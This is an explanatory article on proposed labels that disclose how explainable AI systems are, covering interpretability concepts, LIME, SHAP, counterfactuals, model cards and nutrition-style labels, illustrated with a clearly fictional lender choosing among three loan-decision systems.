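# Labels that disclose how explainable and transparent an AI system is

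## What a label for AI explainability is

An explainability label is a short, standardised summary that shows a non-expert how far a person can understand an AI system, what kind of explanation comes with it, and how well that explanation matches what the system computes. No such label has become standard, although researchers have proposed labels for other properties of AI models. For example, a consumer lender could use one when it must choose among three systems for deciding loan applications and then tell applicants how they can understand the one it bought. The lender, the systems and all their figures are fictional.

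System A is a points-based scorecard. It uses eight inputs: income, existing debt, missed payments, savings, years in the current job, length of credit history, number of recent credit applications and size of the loan. A one-page table gives the points for each input, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 60. System B uses the same eight inputs with boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and boosting means training many small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. B combines 400 trees into an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%. Since nobody can take in 400 trees, the vendor supplies a second program, a feature-attribution explainer, which scores each input's influence on the output. System C is a language model of the kind used in chatbots. It takes the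 application as input and outputs a decision, followed by a paragraph of reasons.

Suppose a woman with three missed payments applies and all three systems refuse her. With A, the loan officer can show her the table: she has 52 points, and a clean payment record would have added 15. With B, the officer shows her a bar chart in which missed payments have the longest bar. C produces a fluent paragraph about missed payments and the strain on her household budget. These explanations sound similar, but they come from different sources. A's table is the decision rule itself, B's chart is a second program's description of the program that made the decision, and C's paragraph is further output from the model that made the decision, which may or may not describe how the model reached it. An explainability label is meant to show that difference to people who will never inspect the systems.

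The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of that processing (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). As published, the directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). A duty to explain individual decisions doesn't by itself give the lender a way to compare AI products before buying one, which is what a label would provide.

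### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's purpose, data, design, testing and limits. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model from its own structure. Explainability is how well a given audience can understand a system's behaviour, either from its structure or from added explanations.

A system can be transparent without being interpretable. Suppose System B's vendor publishes the training data, the code, all 400 trees, the test results and a list of known weaknesses. The system is then highly transparent, but its interpretability is low. A loan officer who prints out the trees still cannot follow any refusal, because each one combines 400 separate paths. If the officer then switches on the explainer, it produces a ranked list of eight influences. This improves explainability, at least for that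 officer, but the model itself is as hard to read as before. Conversely, System A would be interpretable but not transparent if its vendor kept the points table as a trade secret that even the lender could not see.

The Court of Justice of the European Union distinguished disclosure from explanation in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer the contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever runs such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles actually used, so that the person can understand which of their personal data were used and how. Providing only the algorithm is not enough because it is not "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation".

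Other writers use the same three words differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works, which is close to interpretability as defined above. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats interpretability and explainability as two components of transparency, and defines both with experts as the audience. Górski counts a model as interpretable if someone well versed in machine learning can in principle understand it. Many models would meet this test even though most loan applicants could not understand them. The draft international standards that Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023) compare in *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* define transparency much as it is defined here, by the availability of information. But they use "interpretability" far more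 broadly, to cover how easily a person can grasp what a system is for and whether it is working as intended.

The field shows little sign of settling on one usage. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) found no consensus on either "explainability" or "interpretability" in the AI standards community, and *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) still found no universally applicable definition of an explainable system. A label therefore has to define its terms and specify its audience before it sets its grades. Otherwise, if A's vendor uses "highly interpretable" to mean that an applicant can follow the model, and B's vendor uses it to mean that a data scientist can, the lender is comparing two different properties under one name.

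### Built-in and added explanations

System A is an intrinsically interpretable model, meaning its form and size are simple enough for a person to understand directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that a simple model is its own best explanation because it represents itself perfectly. Size matters as much as form. In the strictest sense Lipton considers, a model is interpretable only if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A scorecard that adds up eight numbers easily passes this test, but one with 800 inputs would not. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable as a class, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A label that said only "uses decision trees" would therefore be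 little help to the lender. Lipton also cites a 2011 technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, which weights and adds up inputs much as a scorecard does.

B relies on a post-hoc explainer, a separate method that explains a model's outputs after training. Such methods let a vendor keep a complicated model and still offer reasons, but those reasons can be wrong about the model. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes (some papers call this fidelity or correctness). Faithfulness is hardly an issue for A, provided the lender uses the table on the desk. C doesn't fit either description neatly, because its reasons don't come from a separate program but don't expose the model's structure either. Lipton groups natural-language explanations with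 the post-hoc kind, and points out that people also give reasons for their decisions without revealing how their brains arrived at them.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one case, such as why B refused this applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how much weight B gives to income across all applicants. Neither can replace the other, because income might be the most important input overall and still have almost no effect on the refusal of a well-paid applicant with three missed payments. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make the same general point that features which matter globally may not matter locally. Nannini and colleagues note that needs also vary by audience. In their account, someone subject to a decision may need grounds to contest it or a way to change it, while a developer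 wants to find faults and an auditor wants to know whether the system is ready for use. The lender choosing a product will look mostly for global explanations, and its applicants for local ones.

### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

Most feature-attribution explainers on offer descend from, or compete with, two methods called LIME and SHAP.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a decision by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. To explain B's refusal, LIME would generate many altered versions of the application and record B's output for each. It would then fit a short weighted sum, limited to a handful of inputs, that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible, counting versions more heavily if they closely resemble the real application. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the surrogate *g* that minimises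 L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L measures how badly *g* imitates the model *f* near the case in hand, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. The surrogate holds only near that case, so a different applicant gets a different one.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no short sum that approximates it well. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user that estimate, which a label could include. LIME also draws its altered versions at random, so a second run can give somewhat different weights, though its inventors considered the method fairly robust to this. Stability is the general term for how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the explainer runs again.

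An example in the same paper shows why a buyer might want explanations as well as an accuracy figure. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class.

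SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. It starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, then adds the facts about the applicant one at a time and records how each changes the prediction. Suppose B's average estimate is an 8% chance of default, its estimate for the refused applicant is 18%, and only two inputs make a difference. Adding her missed payments first raises the estimate from 8% to 13%, and adding her debt then raises it to 18%. In the other order, debt raises it from 8% to 10%, and missed payments raise it to 18%. Missed payments account for 5 points in one order and 8 in the other, and their SHAP value is the average, 6.5. Debt gets 3.5. These values and the base value add up to the prediction (8 + 6.5 + 3.5 = 18). With all eight inputs, there are 40,320 possible orders.

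Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only this averaging satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. This proof is an advantage over methods that rely on rules of thumb. But it applies to the exact values, which are hard enough to calculate that software usually approximates them. Several of the approximations assume that inputs vary independently, which income, savings and debt in a loan file do not, so a bar chart of the contributions can mislead even when they add up to the output.

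A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They define a counterfactual as a case in which certain variables change, all others stay constant, and the model returns a different result. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The applicant learns nothing about the model's inner workings, which Wachter and colleagues consider a merit because few people could use a description of millions of interacting variables. With A, she can read counterfactuals from the table (a clean record would have brought her to 67 points), but with B somebody has to search for them.

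The smallest change isn't always useful. In one of Górski's examples, a 55-year-old learns that the lender would have approved the loan at 50. Applicants can't change their age, though they might use the explanation as evidence of age discrimination. They could act on advice to cancel some credit cards. The Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?* recommends an interactive form in which people change the salary or the place of residence and see how the result changes. It also says providers must evaluate explanations with the people who will use them. Such testing shows comprehensibility in the sense that matters for a label, which is how well the intended reader understands an explanation or the label itself.

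### Labels, cards, seals and notices

A label lets people who are not experts compare products, so it has to be short and take the same form on every product. It often has several levels, such as letters from A to G or traffic-light colours.

A card is a longer structured document about a model, a dataset, an explanation method or a metric, read mainly by experts. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known kind, the model card. In one or two pages, it covers a model's intended and unsuitable uses, the data behind its evaluation, and its performance for different groups of people, among other things. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would read the cards too. However, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes such documents as still rather technical, and *Certification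 labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) describes AI documentation as tailored to regulators and experts. Explainability has only a small place in the original model card, which includes interpretability methods among its optional extras.

A certification seal shows only that a product has met some threshold. If the lender found the same seal on A, B and C, it would know that all three had passed, but not which of them its applicants could understand. A notice that AI wrote a text or is answering in a chat gives even less information. Schneeberger and colleagues list the duty of chatbots to identify themselves among the transparency obligations in the proposed EU AI Act, but this duty concerns the presence of AI, not how it works. Górski complains that people affected by automated decisions tend to get either too little information, such as being told only that a "black box" was involved,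 or too much, in the form of formulas and weights with no connection to their own situation, and labels aim for something in between.

### From food labels to consumer labels for models

Labels for AI explainability are modelled on the nutrition and energy labels on consumer products. The American Nutrition Facts panel began to appear on packaged food after a 1990 law, according to *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft later designed a "privacy nutrition label" for companies' privacy policies, and *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) applied the idea to the data used to train models. Consumer labels also influenced model cards, which reached a wider research audience at a conference in January 2019. Mitchell and colleagues based the cards' section on unsuitable uses partly on the warnings on food and toys.

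Later in 2019, *Towards generating consumer labels for machine learning models* (Seifert, Scherzinger and Wiese) proposed a label for lay people. It named three groups of readers: those who operate a system, those who carry out its decisions, and those whom the decisions concern. At the lender, these would be the management, the loan officer and the applicant. The label should help them recognise when human judgement ought to override the machine. The vision paper surveyed properties a label might capture and looked ahead to a service that would generate labels partly or fully automatically. *The Care Label Concept* (2021) presented a design for people who want to use a model as they use kitchenware, without studying it first. Fischer and colleagues showed practitioners prototype labels covering the predictive quality and resource use of image classifiers, and one practitioner said it was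 like looking for a washing machine in a store.

The comparison with energy labels is apt, but explanations have no agreed standard test. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy's page *The energy label for washing machines and washer-dryers*, the figures for every machine refer to one washing programme, "eco 40-60", so buyers can compare machines. For explanations, Seifert and colleagues had already treated the feasibility of benchmarking as an open question, and Schneeberger and colleagues report that a 2022 roadmap from Germany's standards bodies still called for concrete, testable requirements for explanation methods.

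## Which facts a label discloses

Before anyone can grade an explanation, someone has to decide which facts about it belong on the label. General AI documentation is little help. *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, from AI Usage Cards, lists ten frameworks for models, datasets, audits and other subjects, and none deals mainly with explanation methods. The most detailed proposals come from researchers writing for other experts. Their forms are far too long for a label, but they contain most of the facts a label might include.

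### Cards for explanation methods

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, searched the research literature for properties that people want from explanations and turned them into a form with 36 fields under five dimensions. Nine functional fields describe what a method can handle, such as which kinds of data and model, and whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate program. Ten operational fields cover its use, including how much the reader needs to know beforehand and whether the explanation is causal. Eleven usability fields cover properties that matter to the recipient, including soundness (also called faithfulness) and completeness (how well an explanation of one case carries over to similar cases). Four safety fields cover properties such as stability and how much an explanation reveals about the model or its training data. The last two fields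 record how the method was validated, through user studies or simulated tests.

Some usability fields are directly relevant to lending, such as whether a refused applicant can act on an explanation and whether the explanation takes into account when events happened. According to Sokol and Flach, if three outstanding loans count equally against an applicant, she will find the most recent one the most natural reason.

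The paper comes with a completed sheet for LIME, the surrogate method. Under soundness, the sheet recommends measuring the surrogate's error around the case itself, around the nearest point where the model's decision flips, and across the whole dataset. It gives no figures, because the error depends on the model that LIME is explaining. A label for a product can include figures, since the vendor has a specific model to test. The vendor of System B, the 400 boosted trees with an added explainer, can measure how faithful its explainer is to those trees.

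The LIME sheet also shows why the implementation matters. By default, LIME's own software sorts numbers such as age into bands before it generates its altered cases. To query the model, it must then pick a random value within each band, and this adds randomness that the theory does not require. Sokol and Flach therefore want each sheet to state whether it describes the algorithm or a particular implementation.

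The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, had found more than 150 explanation tools published between 2015 and 2021. It feared that developers facing so many would pick one merely as a formality. The Partnership's *Making It Easier to Compare the Tools for Explainable AI* proposes a one-page summary of each tool, called the XAI Toolsheet (XAI is short for explainable AI), with 22 dimensions. Eight are metadata, such as the developer, release year and licence. Another eight, under utility, cover the data, models and tasks that the tool supports and whether its explanations are local or global. The remaining six, under usability, include the format of the explanations and whether users can adapt them to different readers. The organisation introduced the Toolsheet at a July 2022 workshop, *Evaluating Ethical AI Tools*, and planned to study the prototype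 through interviews that autumn.

The Toolsheet is easy to fill in because a developer could complete nearly all of it from a tool's manual. But none of its 22 dimensions requires measuring how faithful or stable the tool's explanations are, so two tools could have identical Toolsheets and produce explanations of very different quality. The closest dimension is "explainability enhancing features", which covers any extra metrics that a tool offers.

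### Saliency Cards and the people who tried them

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) focused on feature attribution, which researchers often call saliency, especially when the scores appear as a heat map over an image. They reviewed 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations of methods, looked for common attributes, and tried these out on a broad set of methods until they had a list of ten.

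Five of the ten attributes are about methodology. Determinism is whether the same case always gets the same explanation. Hyperparameter dependence is how much the result depends on settings the user chooses, and model agnosticism is whether the method works without access to the model's internals. Computational efficiency is how much computation the method needs. Semantic directness is how easily someone can understand what the scores mean without learning the algorithm. Three more attributes, grouped under sensitivity, cover whether the scores change as they should when the input, the outcome they explain or the model changes. The last two are about perceptibility: minimality is how far a method avoids highlighting unnecessary inputs, and perceptual correspondence is whether the picture a viewer sees matches the underlying scores. The methodology attributes describe the method, while the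 sensitivity and perceptibility attributes report test results.

Boggust and colleagues then interviewed nine people, among them machine-learning researchers, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Eight had used saliency methods before, and all eight had picked them because they were popular in earlier work, rarely considering whether a method suited the task. Using the cards, they ranked the attributes by what their work required, compared methods on those attributes, and settled on one within a few minutes. The consultant prioritized semantic directness because business clients had to understand the results. The biologist wanted minimality because colleagues might otherwise have to check hundreds of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods wanted the opposite, fearing that a sparse explanation would leave out an input the model shouldn't be using.

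The study had only nine participants, four of them from the researchers' own professional network, and the interviews did not test whether the newly chosen methods worked any better. It is decent evidence that specialists will use such fields when they have them, but much weaker evidence about lay readers. Only the radiologist was new to saliency methods, and that interview covered five of the ten attributes.

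### A setting that can hide a fracture

Boggust and colleagues describe one technical setting that might belong on a label for non-experts, although most do not. It is the baseline image used by integrated gradients, an attribution method for neural networks. The method moves in small steps from the baseline, which is usually entirely black, to the real image and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by how far the pixel differs from the baseline. In an X-ray, however, black pixels can indicate a fracture. These pixels don't differ from a black baseline, so they score zero even if the model based its whole diagnosis on them. If a vendor kept the default setting, the fracture would look unimportant on the resulting heat map. The example is hypothetical, but the radiologist in the study worried that software vendors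 might get such settings wrong.

System B has a similar setting. Its SHAP chart starts from the average estimate for all applicants, 8%, and splits the 10-point gap between that and the refused woman's 18% into bars. If the vendor started instead from the average for approved applicants, say 4%, the bars would have to add up to 14 points, and their order might change. Both charts would be legitimate, but the first explains why she looks riskier than the average applicant and the second why she looks riskier than the people who got loans. She could not tell from the bars which comparison they showed. A sensible rule would be to disclose a setting if changing it could change the reason an applicant receives. By that rule, the label would disclose the comparison group, and most other settings can stay in the card.

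### Labels and leaflets for wider audiences

The best-known label in commercial use comes from Twilio, an American company whose software handles businesses' messages and calls with customers. Axios' *"Nutrition labels" aim to boost trust in AI* (2023) reported its launch that August. According to IMD's *AI nutrition labels* (2025), the head of the project considered model cards too technical for many of Twilio's customers. Every Twilio product that uses generative AI must now have a completed label before it moves beyond the pilot stage.

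One of these labels, Twilio's *Predictions Nutrition Facts Label*, describes the same kind of model as System B. It covers a feature that estimates whether a customer will buy something or leave. Only one of its fifteen entries, "Base Model", bears on how understandable the model is, and it lists "Gradient Boosted Trees". The label doesn't give the number of trees or the inputs, and it doesn't mention explanations. Six other entries concern data, such as how long Twilio keeps it (30 days) and whether an outside vendor receives it (no).

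The label includes one graded scale, the "privacy ladder". Twilio defines four levels, based on whether a model uses personal data and whether it serves one customer or many. Predictions is at level 2 because it uses personal data but builds a separate model for each customer. The label has no similar scale for explainability, which fits its purpose, described in Twilio's *AI Nutrition Fact Labels* as explaining how a model uses customer data and handles privacy and compliance.

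Twilio's *AI Nutrition Facts for Conversation Intelligence* has the same fields for a product that runs on OpenAI's language models. If System B and System C, the language model that writes its own reasons, had labels like these, the lender would learn that B was built from decision trees and C was a GPT model, but it would learn more about data retention than about either model. The Predictions label also has four entries that read "N/A", only one of them with a note. For "Human in the Loop", a buyer cannot tell whether "N/A" means that nobody reviews the predictions or that human review does not apply.

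Galdon Clavell (2024), in *AI Auditing*, proposed an "AI leaflet" modelled on the leaflet in a medicine box. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the proposal without necessarily endorsing it. The leaflet covers the system's purpose, the people involved in its decisions, its data, its model, its effects on different groups and the ways to appeal. The section on the model includes the method and the reasons for choosing it, so B's vendor would have to justify using 400 trees when a scorecard might have been enough. In the redress section, under "explainability profiling", the vendor describes every test of the system's explainability and the results.

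This field comes closest to what an explainability label needs, but the template specifies no tests. B's vendor could fill it in by reporting that its own staff liked the bar chart, while a rival could report a careful measurement of faithfulness. Galdon Clavell also says the leaflet is for a "tech-savvy audience", with a separate rating scheme for ordinary users.

Neural Seal, a hackathon prototype, is much closer to a consumer label. In *AI Safety Entrepreneurship White Paper*, Balasubramaniyam, Aliku and Simkins describe a colour-coded grade from A to D with a QR code that links to further details. A company answers a questionnaire about where it uses AI, how independently the AI decides and how people supervise it, and a scoring model turns the answers into the grade. The planned details include "Model Interpretability & Risk Analysis", marked "future ideas". The grade therefore reflects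 how much AI a company uses and how closely people watch it. The lender's systems A, B and C could easily get the same grade if the same loan officer reviewed all their decisions.

The table compares the six formats on the two facts that matter most for explainability.

| Format | Intended readers | How understandable is the model? | How good are its explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability Fact Sheet (Sokol and Flach) | Researchers and practitioners | Partly: whether the model explains itself | Yes: soundness, completeness, stability and user studies |
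| XAI Toolsheet (Partnership on AI) | Practitioners choosing a tool | No: only which models the tool supports | No required measurement |
| Saliency Card (Boggust and colleagues) | Users of feature attribution | No | Yes: results of sensitivity and perceptibility tests |
| AI Nutrition Facts (Twilio) | Business customers | Only the type of model | No |
| AI leaflet (Galdon Clavell) | Technically minded buyers and users | Method and justification | Yes, but with tests of the vendor's choice |
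| Neural Seal (Balasubramaniyam and colleagues) | Consumers | Planned | No separate field |

Neither of the formats for non-experts, Twilio's and Neural Seal's, reports the quality of explanations. One likely reason is that a vendor can look up its model type in a minute but has to run an experiment to find out how faithful its explainer is. Another is that the results are hard to put into plain words. Even experts need help with the metrics, and researchers have since proposed a separate document for them, the XAI Evaluation Card.

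### Applicants, lenders and auditors need different fields

A short label can't hold 36 fields, so the choice of fields depends on who will read it. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose by reducing 17 properties from earlier work to six desiderata, or desirable qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does. Robustness covers both stability and whether explanations hold up on unusual cases. Intuitiveness is how understandable an explanation is to lay people, and verifiability is whether an expert can check it against existing knowledge. An actionable explanation suggests what someone could do to change the result, and a scalable one remains practical to compute for large models.

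Krutský and colleagues linked these qualities to people's roles. An applicant mainly wants to know how to change the decision, and so needs intuitiveness and actionability. The lender wants to check the system against its own experience before relying on it, and so needs robustness and verifiability. For example, if B's chart showed missed payments lowering the risk of default, any loan officer would know that something was wrong. An auditor checking compliance needs verifiability and scalability. They also matched qualities to the type of decision. They class loans with jobs, university places and welfare as access to rights or resources, where verifiability and actionability matter most. They developed the scheme by reasoning and illustrated it with software that watches students for cheating, so it is a sensible starting point but still needs testing on real readers.

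B's chart is the least useful to the applicant. In the SHAP example, her debt had a score of 3.5 points, but taking debt out of the calculation lowers her estimate from 18% to 13%, rather than to the 14.5% that the score might suggest, because debt and missed payments reinforce each other in the model. The score is a fair share of the total and does not predict what would happen if she paid the debt off. Sokol and Flach's sheet for LIME contains a similar warning that its scores cannot precisely guide a person's future actions. An applicant who wants advice needs a counterfactual, and the label should state whether the system provides one.

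Speed hardly matters to her, but it might matter to an auditor. When Boggust and colleagues timed methods on one image, LIME and one version of SHAP took on the order of ten seconds, while the simplest methods took about a hundredth of a second. At ten seconds each, 10,000 explanations would take more than a day, though a loan file with eight inputs should be much faster to explain than an image. Unlike the others, the lender also has an interest in limiting detail, because a detailed explanation can reveal the model's exact thresholds and help people game it. Sokol and Flach accept that a tool for certification will usually reveal more than a tool for customers, which is a good argument for keeping a more detailed card behind the public label.

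The proposals disagree in principle only about faithfulness. Krutský and colleagues consider it essential for every reader, since an unfaithful explanation is useless at best. Boggust and colleagues think the word is too broad to be useful, because methods often pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others, and not every user needs a method to pass them all. One of their interviewees compared models and needed scores that changed with the model. Another, a fairness researcher, needed scores that responded to changes in the input, because otherwise a method might show race or age as unimportant when changing it would change the decision. These positions are easier to reconcile on a label than in theory. The lender's applicants will hear that certain inputs led to a refusal, so the lender needs to know whether changing those inputs changes B's output. A faithfulness field is useful if it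 names the test as well as the result.

### A minimal list of fields

No organisation has published an agreed short list of fields for an explainability label. The list below includes a field only if a different entry could change which system the lender buys or what an applicant can do after a refusal. It therefore leaves out licence, release year and computing time, which can go in the card.

The form also needs fixed wording for gaps, to avoid the ambiguity of Twilio's "N/A". For System A, the scorecard, the faithfulness entry would be "does not apply: the points table is the decision rule". This follows Sokol and Flach's view that soundness is only an issue when a separate method produces the explanation. If System C's vendor had never checked the model's written reasons, its entry would have to be "not tested". If both entries were blank or a dash, the strongest case would look the same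 as the weakest.

All the entries for System B are fictional, including the test results.

| Field | Entry for System B | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Estimates the chance of default; the lender refuses above 12% | Everyone |
| Model | 400 boosted decision trees with eight inputs; a person cannot follow a decision by reading them | Lender, auditor |
| Source of explanation | A separate program (SHAP) that scores each input's influence on the estimate | Everyone |
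| Scope | One decision at a time; a summary across all applicants on request | Lender |
| Comparison group | The average of all past applicants | Applicant, auditor |
| Faithfulness | In 83% of 1,000 test cases, removing the input with the longest bar changed the estimate more than removing any other | Everyone |
| Stability | The same three inputs came top in 91% of repeat runs | Lender, auditor |
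| Comprehensibility | 31 of 50 applicants could name the main reason for a refusal after seeing the chart | Applicant, lender |
| Advice on changing the outcome | None; the chart does not show what would lead to approval | Applicant |
| Known limits | The explainer treats inputs as independent, although income, savings and debt tend to move together | Auditor |
| Testing | By the vendor, on version 2.1, in May 2026; no outside check | Lender, auditor |

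## Classes of models that can be understood directly

In the list of fields above, System B's vendor had to disclose that a person cannot follow a decision by reading the model. A label needs a rule for when a vendor may claim that a person can. The rule cannot depend on the type of model alone, because the model's size also matters and "easy to read" has more than one meaning.

### Three ways to understand a model

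Lipton separates three notions of transparency. Simulatability, the strict test described earlier, requires that a person can work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time. Decomposability requires that every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words. Algorithmic transparency requires that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always reaches the same solution.

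System A, the scorecard, is simulatable and also decomposable, because each row of its table has a plain meaning, such as the number of points deducted for a missed payment. Whether it also has algorithmic transparency depends on how the vendor chose the points. If the vendor fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights, repeating the process on the same loan records would produce the same table. If a committee chose the points in a meeting, nobody could prove much about the procedure, though the table would be just as easy to use.

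Decomposability sets the strictest requirements for inputs, since it rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Readers can still misinterpret a decomposable model. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader can know exactly how the weight is used in the calculation and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

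Later writers changed the third notion, algorithmic transparency. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it means understanding how a model gets from an input to an output, rather than how training produced the model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the three notions as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's versions of the notions are not nested, as the committee's scorecard shows.

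Billa and colleagues assign each family of models one main notion: simulatability for trees, decomposability for linear and additive models, and algorithmic transparency for nearest neighbours. The table below applies all three notions, in Lipton's sense, to eight families, including two not yet described. A generalised additive model (GAM) fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the curves' values. A nearest-neighbour model stores past cases and predicts the most common outcome among those most similar to the new case.

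| Family | Can a person work through all of it? | Does each part have a meaning? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes, if short | Yes, if the inputs do | Depends on how the vendor set the points |
| Linear model | Only with few inputs | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes |
| Decision tree | Only if shallow | Yes: each branch is a question | Partly: most methods pick one question at a time and may miss the best tree |
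| Rule list | Only if short | Yes, though each rule depends on those before it | Partly, as for trees |
| Generalised additive model | Rarely: the reader must take values off curves | Yes: one curve per input | Yes for classic versions, less so for boosted or neural ones |
| Nearest neighbours | No, beyond a few dozen stored cases | Partly: the neighbours are real cases, but the measure of similarity mixes all inputs | Yes: training only stores the cases |
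| Tree ensemble | No | Partly: each question has a meaning, but one input's effect is spread over hundreds of trees | Partly |
| Neural network | No, unless tiny | Not by design | No |

Most of the cells contain a condition, and the conditions mostly concern size and inputs.

### Why the family name is not enough

A decision tree of depth 3 reaches a decision after at most three yes-or-no questions. It has at most 8 leaves, the end points that hold the decisions, and fits on a postcard. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 12 can have 4,096 leaves and 4,095 questions. Printed at 50 leaves a page, it would fill more than 80 pages. A label could accurately describe either model as a "decision tree".

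The larger tree is easier for an applicant to understand than for an auditor. Each applicant passes through at most 12 questions, so a loan officer could show her the whole route to her refusal in a minute or two. An auditor checking whether any of the 4,096 routes treated older applicants unfairly would have to read them all. Lipton makes the same distinction and suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of a model and one based on the work that a single prediction takes. Total size matters mostly to auditors, and the work per prediction matters mostly to applicants.

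Linear models vary just as much. With eight named inputs, a person can multiply each by its weight and add up the results. The same calculation with 5,000 inputs would take almost 14 hours at ten seconds per input. A vendor can reach that size by starting with 100 facts about each applicant and adding the product of every pair, which gives 5,050 inputs. Most of these, such as "savings times months since last address change", have no intuitive meaning. Vendors have a reason to add such inputs. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data, and that this engineering destroys the decomposability that made the linear model attractive.

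A model can also be easier to understand than its family name suggests. Suppose each of B's 400 boosted trees used only one input. All the trees that used income would then add up to a single curve, and so would the trees for each other input, leaving eight curves that a person could read. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of GAM, use boosting to build curves of this sort. B can't be reduced to eight curves because its inputs interact. In the earlier example, missed payments alone raised the estimate by 5 points and debt alone by 2, but together they raised it by 10. Eight separate curves cannot reproduce those extra 3 points, although a GAM can add a small table for a pair of inputs that interact. Some neural networks can also be read as curves. IGANN, one of the methods Billa and colleagues tested, uses small neural networks to build the curves of a GAM.

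### Three classes with size limits

A label could therefore sort models by what a reader can do with them. No standard sets limits for these classes, so the numbers below are a proposal and should be corrected after testing with readers.

| Class | What the intended reader can do | Proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable as a whole | See the entire model on one page and work out any decision by hand | Scorecard or linear model: 10 inputs. Decision tree: 16 leaves. Rule list: 10 rules |
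| Interpretable in parts | Follow one decision, or the effect of one input, but not the whole model | Decision tree or rule list: 15 questions for the longest decision. Linear model: 50 inputs. GAM: 20 curves and 5 two-input tables. Nearest neighbours: 5 neighbours compared on 10 inputs |
| Not directly interpretable | Nothing without an added explanation | Anything larger, and any model with inputs the reader cannot interpret |

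In a published comparison of interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of 6, or 64 leaves, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The limit was lower for datasets with few inputs, such as a depth of 5 for eight inputs. The limit of 16 leaves is stricter because a loan applicant has less practice and less patience than the model builders they were writing for.

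GAMs belong in the middle class even when they are fairly small. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey that shares its main title with the one by Arrieta and colleagues, calls them highly interpretable only if they are adequately simple, and says they become hard to read when there are more than two possible outcomes. A lender that sorts applications into "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a manager" would have this problem. Nearest-neighbour models raise a privacy problem in lending, because showing an applicant the five most similar past cases reveals other people's finances.

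System A is interpretable as a whole. System B is not directly interpretable, because one decision would involve up to 1,200 questions and a sum of 400 numbers even if each of its trees had a depth of only 3. System C, the language model, is also not directly interpretable, regardless of the reasons it writes. The depth-12 tree and the version of B with one input per tree are interpretable in parts.

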